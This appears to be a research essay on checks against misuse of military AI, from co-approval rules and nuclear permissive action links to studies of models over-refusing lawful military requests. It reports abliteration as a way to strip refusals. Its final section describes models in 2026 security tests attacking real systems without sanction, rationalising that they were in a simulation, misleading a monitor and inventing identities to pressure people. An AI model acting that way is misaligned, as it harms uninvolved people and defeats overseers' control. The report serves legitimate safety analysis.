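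Whether co-approval slows a force depends on what it replaces. Every rule in the table adds delay for a commander who now needs no approval. A ship's captain who can fire on her own authority, for example, would wait 8.3 minutes if two of three people had to approve. But if orders already need the consent of one superior who takes 10 minutes to reply, the same rule would speed them up slightly.

Those minutes matter far more for some tasks than for others. A captain under missile attack has seconds, so a rule that requires several people to approve each shot cannot work. For a planned strike on a fleet a day away, 8.3 minutes is about 0.6 percent of the time available. A campaign takes weeks to prepare, so a government deciding whether to start one has time to wait for many approvers and let them argue. A plotter who wants to move a thousand drones to the capital usually cannot claim that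 he needs an answer in seconds, unless the capital is under attack or he invents an attack on it.

For the fastest tasks, the other approver could be a machine. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggested that one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. On a drone, the second system could run on board and block a shot within a fraction of a second, with no radio link for an enemy to jam. It might also block a shot by mistake, and then the drone would fail to fire at a real missile.

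### When approvers fail together

War tends to break the assumption of independence. Suppose that an attack on a headquarters or a communications network cuts off all three approvers at once with probability 0.2, and that otherwise each is reachable with probability 0.9 as before. The availability of two of three is then

0.8 × 0.972 = 0.778.

A commander beside the weapons needs no link to a distant headquarters, so the attack does not affect her. If she is fit to act with probability 0.9, she is more dependable than a rule requiring two of three approvers, although that rule looked better before the attack was considered. Adding approvers on the same network barely helps, and even a rule requiring six of twelve cannot work with a probability above 0.8.

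Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. In this example the missile that hits the headquarters is the root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever exposed all the approvers to it, such as offices in the same building. A country can't stop its enemy from firing missiles, but it can put the approvers in different cities and on separate networks.

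Corruption can have a common cause too. A president might appoint all three approvers for their loyalty, or a hacker might break into the one model of phone that they all use. If something like this corrupts all three together with probability 0.05, the risk under two of three becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077,

and the risk under unanimity becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051. Two of three is now nearly three times as risky as before, and unanimity about fifty times as risky. Honest approvers can also fail together without any corruption, if they all read the same false report that commandos have seized parliament. They may need separate sources of information as well as separate offices.

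AI systems that approve orders have the same weakness. Davidson's proposal depends on two companies training their systems separately, so that finding a secret loyalty in one company's system gives little reason to expect one in the other's.

One remedy is to draw the approvers from groups with different interests. Simmons describes treaties under which two nations must both consent to an action. A country could similarly require approval from at least one of two senior officers and at least one of two legislative leaders. With the original probabilities and no common causes, this rule gives an availability of 0.99² = 0.980 and a risk of 0.19² = 0.036, close to the figures for two of three. It protects much better against a plotter who controls both officers, because he still needs a corruptible legislator, and the chance that at least one of the two is corruptible is 0.19. Under a two-of-three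 rule with only officers as approvers, two corrupt officers would be enough. However, an enemy who cuts off either pair blocks every order.

Simmons proposes a different remedy for what he calls a decapitation attack, in which the enemy destroys a headquarters before it can pass the launch codes down. His example is a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, the superior commander gives each officer a piece of secret information, but even all twelve together have no better chance of working out the code than an outsider who guesses. When an attack looks likely, the commander sends one further piece, and from then on any two officers can launch, even if the commander is killed. Nuclear planners call this kind of advance permission pre-delegation. Simmons also wants the commander to be able to cancel the arrangement when the danger passes. The launch code would then change and the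 commander's piece would stop working, but the officers would keep their own pieces for the next alert.

With the illustrative probabilities, at least two of twelve approvers would almost always be available, but there is a 34 percent chance that at least two are corruptible, more than three times the risk with a single approver. A government might accept that risk for the few days when its headquarters may be about to be destroyed, but it would be reckless as a permanent rule. Requiring four of the twelve reduces the risk to 2.6 percent and leaves availability almost perfect, provided that the same attack doesn't hit all twelve. Such an attack is more likely to hit officers at the same battery than approvers in different cities.

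### Approving a mission in advance

Several people can approve a whole mission instead of each shot, and the commander and the drones can then act freely within its limits. For example, two of three approvers might authorize the admiral to attack the invading fleet for 72 hours, inside a marked area of sea, with up to 200 drones. If the fleet scatters, she can change targets without asking anyone. The average wait of 8.3 minutes happens once per mission, which is about one second per order if the mission includes 500 orders. The approvers can also authorize the mission before the shooting starts, while communications still work.

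US policy already includes some of what a multi-person approval rule would need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, requires such weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The directive guards against malfunctions and outside interference more than against coups, and input from one operator may be enough to satisfy it. But a weapon that can stop at the limits of its mission could also be designed to stop until two more people approve.

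The directive also requires unanimous approval, but for types of weapon instead of individual orders. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A unanimous rule is tolerable here because the decision usually comes long before the battle, but the directive still exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. In another post, Forethought points out that the government could rescind the directive at any time and says it wants the legislature to set the rules.

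Mission approval gives more protection when the mission is narrow. If the approvers authorize the admiral to "defend the country with all available drones" for a year, they have put her in sole command. If they authorize one strike on one ship, she needs new approval as soon as the ship turns around. Forethought's sliding scale is a compromise between these extremes. A new target inside the fleet might need no further approval, an attack on the enemy's home port might need two approvers, and any armed flight over the country's own cities might need five, including a legislator.

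A plotter would try to keep each change small enough to need only one signature. He might extend the mission area by ten miles every day until it covered the capital. The software should therefore measure each change against the mission that the full group last approved, not only against the previous day's version.

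## What locks on nuclear weapons cost in readiness

No country seems to have fought a war yet with AI weapons that check who is commanding them. Among weapons meant for foreign enemies, nuclear weapons have the longest record of such checks. Since 1945, governments have wanted nuclear weapons to work in a war and to be unusable without permission, and the second aim can get in the way of the first.

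Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they properly order its use, and never to work otherwise. Political scientists call the conflict between these aims the *always/never dilemma*. A state that keeps its warheads on its missiles can fire them within minutes, but a rogue officer may be able to do the same. If the state stores the warheads in pieces at separate sites, the officer can't fire them, but an enemy may destroy them before the state can assemble them.

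Scholars disagree about how strict the dilemma is. In the early work of Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan, as Arceneaux summarizes it in *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), any step that makes an arsenal safer from misuse also makes it more vulnerable to a first strike. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), concluded that the United States had often improved safety, security and effectiveness together. Their example is a warhead design that makes a nuclear explosion very unlikely if the conventional explosive inside goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. But that design protects against accidents, which doesn't require distinguishing lawful orders from unlawful ones, so it is weak evidence that a country can add authorization checks without losing readiness.

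### How the checks work

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. Soldiers can guard the weapon, move it and load it onto an aircraft, but they can't set it off without the code. A government can therefore spread its weapons out, which makes them harder to destroy, without giving every officer who has one the power to start a nuclear war.

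The *two-person rule* requires at least two people for any step that gives access to a weapon or fires it. As Knight-Boyle describes in *All the King's Weapons*, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 US land-based missiles. Both members of a crew turn their keys at the set time to cast one "vote", and two votes launch the missiles. A single rogue officer can't launch them. But the missiles can still launch if six of the ten officers refuse a genuine order, so officers have little power to block an order they think is illegal.

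The order has to pass two identity checks before the crews act. The president contacts a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, and proves who he is with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The centre then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters with the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. The crews compare the message's authentication codes with a sealed card from their safe. The centre can send the message about a minute after the president gives the order, and land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive it. A president warned of an incoming attack might have less than ten minutes to decide, and deciding would probably take longer than the checks.

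The system is fast partly because lawyers review the standing strike options in peacetime. Planners can design a new option during a crisis, with a faster legal review, but they would have time only for a small strike.

An identity check can fail for ordinary reasons. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his identification card for nuclear orders in them, and the FBI later found it in a bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. If a war had begun in those months, a lawful order might have stalled at the identity check.

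### The locks Kennedy ordered

Early nuclear weapons had no locks, so President Truman kept them away from soldiers by leaving them with a civilian agency. He told his defense secretary in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. By 1960 the United States had placed many weapons at NATO bases in Europe, some of them with allied forces. Congressman Chet Holifield recalled at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that members had toured the bases and found that American custody there was only token. They worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country. Harold Agnew, a scientist who advised them, suggested an electronic lock under American control.

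On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those for its own forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner set out five options, the narrowest of which covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964.

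Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a single deranged person, meeting the legal and political requirements of US control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a war, and making a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged person and would deter disobedient troops, but could not fully protect a weapon that an organized group had seized. For that, engineers would have to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

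Wiesner also considered how the locks might reduce readiness. He believed that the device was simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable, but the weapon would not work if the combination failed to arrive. In terms of the formula for a check's cost, he expected r, the chance of a wrongful refusal, to be close to zero, and saw the danger in u, the chance that the check cannot be completed. He argued that any channel that could carry the order to fire could also carry the combination, and that the government could restore the weapons' old readiness by releasing the combinations to American custodians in the field.

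The military still had doubts about the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. He did not want American forces to find their weapons "inoperative" because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield also worried that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause needless delay. He mentioned a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris.

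Wiesner's point about channels is sound if a commander has to wait for an order anyway, since a dead telephone line would block both the order and the combination. It fails for a commander who already has permission to fire if she loses contact, because with a lock she would still need the combination. Releasing the combinations early would let her fire, but then the locks would no longer restrain disobedient troops in a crisis, which was one of the reasons for fitting them.

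The work was still urgent in March 1963, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority. Officials took longer to decide on locks for Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August they postponed the decision until they had a feasibility report.

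Accounts differ on what happened to the Minuteman locks afterwards. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977, because it worried more about a slow launch than an unauthorized one. The Air Force told Congress a decade later that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. It is Blair's word against the Air Force's, on a matter that was secret at the time. If Blair was right, the locks hardly reduced readiness because they provided almost no protection. Officers who think a check is dangerous may quietly disable it, and their government could believe for years that its weapons were locked.

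Many tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, may also have gone without locks for years. James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, reportedly found in 1974 that many of them still had none. If so, much of the Cold War record comes from unlocked weapons, and we can't use it to measure how much locks reduce readiness. The missing locks would not prove that anyone disobeyed Kennedy, whose order covered only weapons for NATO.

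### Giving permission in advance, and taking it back

While engineers were working on the locks, some American commanders could already fire without asking the president first, an arrangement called pre-delegation. In April 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack if they could not reach him in time. The country then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's orders to its forces, so a commander who had to ask first might never have answered an attack.

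Kennedy left these permissions in place, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson changed those orders, as all his advisers wanted. The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992. Submarine crews were technically able to launch their missiles without word from Washington until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting the missiles with a coded device.

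Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The benefits had also shrunk, because better warning and communications made a commander less likely to lose contact with the president before she could fire. This lowered u in the formula, and a rule that had seemed to sacrifice too much readiness in 1959 became acceptable. A rule that drones must ask permission could become acceptable in the same way, but better enemy jamming could reverse that.

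### The president is outside the locks

All these American checks protect the president's control of the weapons from other people, but none of them limits what he can order. Under a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's consent. The biscuit proves that the caller is the president, but not that he is in his right mind or that the attack he wants is legal.

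The reason for this *sole presidential authority* has changed. Truman reserved the decision for himself to keep an overeager general or a colonel acting alone from using the weapons needlessly. Its defenders now argue mainly that one person can respond faster than a committee when missiles are on their way. Feaver distinguishes that case, in which the military wakes the president, from one in which the president wakes the military. Speed is a much weaker argument in the second case because, as Knight-Boyle points out, a president who wants to strike first, with no attack under way, is under no comparable time pressure. Requiring a second person's approval would then reduce readiness only slightly, but the president doesn't need that approval in either case.

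A country that applied nuclear command rules to its drones would therefore guard against a rogue colonel, but not against a president who sends military AI to clear a protest, as in Davidson's scenario. It could instead require more approvals to start an attack than to respond to one.

### Do states in danger hand over control early?

If checks did not weaken a country in war, a state that feared sudden defeat would have no military reason to loosen them. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux studies when states loosen them. He notes that soldiers have to deliver nuclear weapons, so every state must at some point give them the ability to use the weapons. He sorts states into three types by when they do this.

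| Type of control | When commanders can use the weapons | Locks | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Few or none | Accident or unauthorized use | United Kingdom |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Commanders can bypass them | Unintended escalation | Pakistan |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Extensive | A strike on the leadership | India |

Earlier theories named several influences on these choices, such as foreign threats and relations between soldiers and civilians. Vipin Narang, another scholar of nuclear strategy, asked which prevails when they conflict. Arceneaux ranks them, putting the threat of invasion first. A state whose neighbour has far stronger conventional forces and an easy route in hands control of the weapons to the military in peacetime if the regime is secure at home, and early in a crisis if it is not. A regime that has no such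 neighbour but fears a coup or a revolt keeps control until late in a crisis. If neither danger exists, a military used to running its own affairs gets the weapons in peacetime, and a closely supervised one gets them late in a crisis. This scheme fits nine of the ten cases he considers.

Pakistan is the best evidence that a state in danger thinks checks make its weapons less ready for use. India has spent about five and a half times as much as Pakistan on its armed forces since 1998, and Pakistan's main cities lie near the border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, told Arceneaux that India could break through within one or two weeks. Pakistan has also had four military takeovers, so it has strong reasons to keep its weapons under tight control. In peacetime it stores them partly disassembled and protects them with locks that take a twelve-character code. But analysts believe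 the parts are no more than ten kilometres apart, and technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. Khan has written that the custodians must be able to launch even if no order reaches them.

But Pakistan has another reason to hand over control early. It wants India to fear that even a limited invasion could set off a nuclear war, and that threat is more credible if officers near the front can fire the weapons. France did something similar in the Cold War when it gave its First Army the ability to use tactical nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance. So by keeping tight control, Pakistan would weaken its threat as well as lose time. A government that delegated control of ordinary armed drones would gain much less deterrence of this kind.

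India's choice more closely resembles the one about AI checks. Its weapons pass through four stages of readiness, and the prime minister's office must directly authorize each one. At least until the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the nuclear cores, another held the detonators, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that civilian leaders feared that access to the weapons would give the military too much power at home. India thus accepted a slower nuclear force partly to protect civilian rule. It could accept the delay because mountains make a Chinese invasion difficult and its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. If India had faced the kind of threat that Pakistan does, its leaders might have found the delay too dangerous.

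The United Kingdom delegated control of its nuclear weapons although it had no stronger neighbour. The Channel and NATO's armies stood between it and the Soviet Union, and no faction at home threatened the regime. British bombs had no electronic locks, and British submarines still have none on their missiles. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for every submarine, telling the commander what to do if contact with the government is lost. The Ministry of Defence has argued that a lock is unnecessary because so many of the crew must act together to fire. Arceneaux attributes the arrangement to civilian trust in a military that has long run its own affairs. The American experience supports him. The United States fitted coded devices to its own submarine missiles, so the difficulty of reaching a submarine under the sea does not by itself rule out a lock.

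A stronger neighbour does seem to push states to delegate control early, but anyone who looked only at when Britain delegated would have thought it just as fearful. These choices also show only what leaders believe. Pakistan's generals may overestimate how much a lock would delay them, or they may prefer loose control for reasons of their own, since the army runs the programme.

States that loosen control in a crisis may still keep some checks. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, expects Russia to move warheads to its bases and remove their locks early in a crisis. But Russia's procedure for authorizing their use requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. Russia is an authoritarian rival, yet it does not rely on the obedience of whoever holds the weapon, at least in peacetime.

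Weak communications may matter more than these cases suggest. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) argues that a state that fears losing its command links may scatter its weapons and let lower commanders fire them. Scattering alone is not enough, because an enemy could still disarm the whole force by killing the few people able to give the order. An attack on the links could also succeed by delaying the order long enough for the enemy to hit the weapons. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with about 500 targets for an attack on its nuclear weapons and their bases.

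Arceneaux, by contrast, finds that an arsenal's vulnerability explains little about how the three countries he studied controlled their weapons. Britain delegated control before it feared losing its bombers and kept doing so after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because Arceneaux is explaining arrangements that states settled over decades, while Press is mostly worried about what a government might do in the middle of a war as it loses its radars and headquarters. A government could start a war with strict checks on its drones and abandon those checks within weeks.

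### What the absence of a nuclear war can tell us

The United States locked its weapons in Europe and later its submarine missiles, and no one is known to have attacked it or its allies because of the locks. That is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how often the locks would have failed, because deterrence can survive a large loss of readiness. Suppose a country has 400 nuclear weapons and its locks would have stopped one in ten from firing when lawfully ordered. An enemy would still face 360 and would hardly be more tempted to attack. But if a drone force failed to carry out a tenth of its lawful orders in a long war, the loss would hamper it every day.

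No one has tested the locks in a nuclear war, so no one knows how many codes would have arrived after the first explosions. Exercises can show that crews know the procedure and that the equipment works, but they can't reproduce the destruction of the headquarters and networks the procedure depends on.

The benefit of the locks is just as hard to measure. No officer has ever set off a nuclear weapon without permission, but this is true of Britain's unlocked bombs as well as America's locked ones. Careful selection of officers, the two-person rule and luck may all have helped. The record therefore gives no reliable value for either the readiness lost or the benefit gained in the formula. It mainly shows which arrangements governments were willing to accept and when they changed their minds.

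### From one decision to thousands a day

Some of the nuclear experience applies directly to AI weapons. A lock lets a government spread its forces out without spreading the authority to use them, which would be as useful for drones at fifty bases as it was for bombs in Europe. How much a lock reduces readiness depends heavily on who holds the codes and when they release them, so a government can adjust a check as a crisis develops. It can also send the code with the order, as Wiesner suggested, so the check needs no extra message.

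A nuclear force waits decades for an order that may never come, while an AI force would handle routine orders all day. If a code fails to arrive once in every thousand orders, a president who gives one nuclear order has a 99.9 percent chance of getting it through. At the same rate, a drone force that receives 20,000 orders a day would have about 20 failures daily. Most would matter little, since an operator could repeat the order or send another drone. But seeing 20 failures every day would give a commander a constant reason to switch the check off, which nuclear crews never had.

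Frequent orders also make faults easier to find. After a month the drone force would have checked 600,000 orders, and its engineers would know how often codes went missing, at which bases and in what weather. They could fix many of the faults before a war. But they would learn little from ordinary faults about what would happen if an enemy cut every link at once, and about that they would be almost as ignorant as Lemnitzer was in 1962.

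Governments also tolerate delay with nuclear weapons because a single unauthorized launch could kill millions. One misused drone does far less harm, so full nuclear-style checks would be hard to justify for every drone. They make more sense for orders that commit thousands of drones.

Nuclear locks are also much simpler than some of the checks proposed for AI. A permissive action link compares one number with another and makes no legal judgment. Even if locks had worked perfectly in every crisis since 1962, we could infer almost nothing from that about how often a trained model would refuse a lawful order because it misread the law or the facts.

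## When an AI wrongly refuses a lawful order, or accepts an unlawful one

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon fails if the code is missing or if the wrong person has it. A trained model that decides whether an order is lawful can also fail by misreading the order, the law or the facts. It may refuse an admiral's lawful order to strike an invading fleet, or accept a plotter's order to surround parliament. Only wrongful refusals count towards r in the formula for how much a check weakens defence. But the obvious ways to lower r also let more unlawful orders through, so designers can't set it independently.

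### Why the two errors pull against each other

In effect, the model scores each order for how suspicious it looks and refuses those above a cutoff. No cutoff prevents every mistake, because some lawful orders look more suspicious than some coup orders. Lawful orders in a war can look very strange, as when the admiral has to send armed drones over her own capital to meet a missile attack, and a plotter tries to make his orders look routine. Lowering the cutoff blocks more coup orders but also more lawful ones. A better model separates the two more cleanly and can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given model, designers have to accept more of one kind to get less of the other.

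FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* when they tried to stop a military model from refusing legitimate questions. They used *abliteration*, which compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction in which the two differ, and removes that direction from the model. Each row below is one altered version of the same model.

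| Legitimate military queries answered | Harmful prompts still refused | Average change in scores on military tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% |
| 39.2% | 79% | −0.1% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% |

The early gains in answer rate had smaller side effects than the later ones. Between the first two rows, the answer rate rose by 36 points and refusals of harmful prompts fell by 16. Between the last two, the answer rate rose by only 5 points, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 30, and the model became noticeably worse at its job. The harmful prompts didn't involve armed forces, so the middle column doesn't measure how many coup orders each version would accept.

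The same pattern appears in comparisons between models. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between a model's safety score and how often it refuses harmless requests.

### One coup order among 100,000

Coup orders are so rare that even a very accurate model will refuse far more legitimate orders than coup orders. Suppose a drone force receives 100,000 legitimate orders and one coup order over five days, and its model refuses 0.1 percent of legitimate orders and 99 percent of coup orders. The model would refuse 100 legitimate orders and, almost certainly, the coup order, so about 99 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. Officers would soon learn that a refusal is nearly always a mistake and demand an override, which the plotter could also use.

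Designers could have the model judge only a few grave kinds of order, such as firing on a government building or moving a large armed force towards the capital, and leave the rest to fixed rules. If 500 of the legitimate orders are of these kinds, the model wrongly refuses 0.5 of them on average. But a plotter may find another kind of order that serves his purpose. If he does so one time in five, the chance of stopping him falls to 79 percent.

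The model could also send doubtful orders to a human instead of refusing them. A referral does less harm than a refusal, so the designers can set a lower cutoff for referring an order than they would for refusing one. Suppose the model now refers 1 percent of legitimate orders and 99.9 percent of coup orders. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly refuses 1 percent of the legitimate orders she sees and stops 95 percent of the coup orders she sees.

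| Design | Legitimate orders refused | Legitimate orders that wait for a human | Chance of stopping the coup order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges every order | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Model judges only grave orders | 0.5 | 0 | 79% |
| Model refers doubtful orders | 10 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Model refers doubtful grave orders | 0.05 | 5 | 76% |

With the last design, a reviewer would see about one legitimate order a day and wrongly refuse one every 100 days. In exchange, the design would have a 24 percent chance of missing the coup order, which would then go through unless another safeguard, such as co-approval, caught it. The reviewer also has to be honest and reachable.

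These averages don't show that a model's mistake can affect many more drones than a lost code. If a code fails to reach one drone, an operator can send another drone. But if all 200 drones run the same model and it misreads the admiral's order, all 200 will refuse it.

### How often models refuse legitimate military requests

None of the studies below measured r. They gave language models questions or scenarios rather than giving orders to weapons, and their results vary greatly.

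The highest refusal rates come from FitzGerald and colleagues. US Army veterans, including one who had spent 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 queries that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The 31 public models answered between 1.5 percent of them (GPT 5 Nano) and 66.7 percent (DeepSeek R1). Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39 percent and GPT 5.2 answered 4 percent. The veterans picked queries that models were likely to refuse, so models would answer a much larger share of a soldier's ordinary questions. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and stands to gain from showing that the public ones refuse too much.

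Military training alone did not remove the refusals. The company's EdgeRunner 20B answered 3 percent of the queries, the same as the general-purpose OpenAI model it was built from. EdgeRunner Medium, built from a Mistral model, answered 64 percent, perhaps because the Mistral model refused less to begin with. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model needs its own training from an earlier stage, without the examples that teach it to refuse such queries. They would keep safety behaviours that don't obstruct a mission. This approach allows for an authorization check, but someone would have to add it deliberately.

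*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. The models' average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent, and outright refusals were rare. Some refusals seemed to be triggered by single phrases, such as "hostile intent". The veterans' queries may have drawn more refusals because a model can pick out the correct rule about an attack and still refuse to help with one. A good score also doesn't show that a model would refuse an order that breaks the rule.

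*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning an actual operation, which is closer to what a commander would ask for. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7 percent to 18.4 percent, with GPT-5.4 Pro the highest. The three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though the researchers had removed the countries' names, but no model refused a scenario from post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was similar. A commander could hardly plan around a refusal rate that varied from one conflict to another.

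When the models did answer, their plans complied with the law of armed conflict between 31 and 92 percent of the time. Li and colleagues call refusal and compliance "completely decoupled", which overstates their results, because the three smallest models refused least and their plans broke the law most often. Among the strongest models, though, Claude Opus 4.6 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.4 Pro and its plans complied slightly more often, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean unlawful plans.

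A drone that has lost its link may have to use a model small enough to run on board to judge an order. Li and colleagues compressed one such model, Llama-3.2-3B, to about a quarter of its size. Its compliance fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent, and it still took 17 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop. Newer small models will do better, but a government that tests a large model and then installs a compressed copy on its drones should test the copy too.

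### Whether models recognize a seizure of power

Models are fairly good at rejecting openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) concludes that leading models can already do this, and describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight of them 322 prompts seeking violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians.

A plotter would avoid giving openly unlawful orders. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. Hall then asked for harmless-looking changes to software whose code plainly served an authoritarian purpose, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database. All five models complied almost every time. On this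 evidence, a model might refuse an order to surround parliament with drones and still help to move them there for "maintenance", because the second order looks suspicious only when seen alongside the plotter's other orders.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, asked 24 models for help with 576 ways of shifting power. The models refused 3 percent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone and 24 percent of requests to take it from somebody else, rising to 41 percent when a whole society would lose power. The requests asked for advice and named no illegal means, and people often take power from others legitimately, for example by winning an election. The refusal rates therefore don't show how often models would help with a coup, and some of the refusals may have been mistakes. Models that refused more requests to take power from others also tended to refuse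 more of the requests that shifted no power.

Two of their other results matter for a force at war. The odds of refusal for power-shifting requests roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, so r might rise if the admiral's order reached the drones through an AI staff officer. Models were also slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, but when the two sides were American and Chinese, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

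A check also has to work after a coup, when a usurper issues the rules. Pattison and colleagues asked 18 versions of leading models for help getting around rules set by 19 kinds of authority, from landlords to military commands. The models refused 75 percent of the requests where the rule was unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. They helped in only a third of the cases where the rule came from someone with no right to impose it. An automated grader found that the models had discussed reasons to doubt the rule in more than half of the refusals, though human reviewers considered that count too generous. Such a model might help a usurper by refusing to help loyal officers get around his orders.

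Greater willingness to break rules did not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to get around bad rules, but also with 34 percent of requests to get around good ones. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were best at telling good rules from bad ones, though no model did it well.

There is some evidence that a model can refuse at home what it allows abroad, as a check would have to do to avoid weakening a country in a foreign war. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models refused the same political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. But the models also held back from helping with peaceful rallies in support of the government, so they were not simply enforcing loyalty or the law. The pattern resembled Chinese censorship, which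 especially targets anything that helps people organize. Liu and colleagues can't say how the models acquired it. A government that trained its own check might likewise end up with one that refuses whatever the government fears.

### Judging authority and reality in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

In 2026 several models had to judge in practice whether they could attack a target. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also weren't told which systems were fair targets. The order to attack was genuine, but the information that came with it was false, much like a plotter's report that parliament is full of foreign commandos.

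One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is a good reason to tell a model explicitly what it may attack and on whose authority.

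Claude Mythos 5's behavior was more worrying. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it wasn't, and put harmful code where outside systems installed it. When Anthropic edited the record to make those signs clearer, the model attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Pursuing the task seems to have biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

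This supports having one part of a system plan an action and another decide whether it may go ahead. But the second part needs the evidence itself, not just the planner's account of it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led one of the company's newer automated monitors to classify the target as simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. It ran a single security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In some cases, agents invented online identities to put pressure on a real person, Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute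 flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

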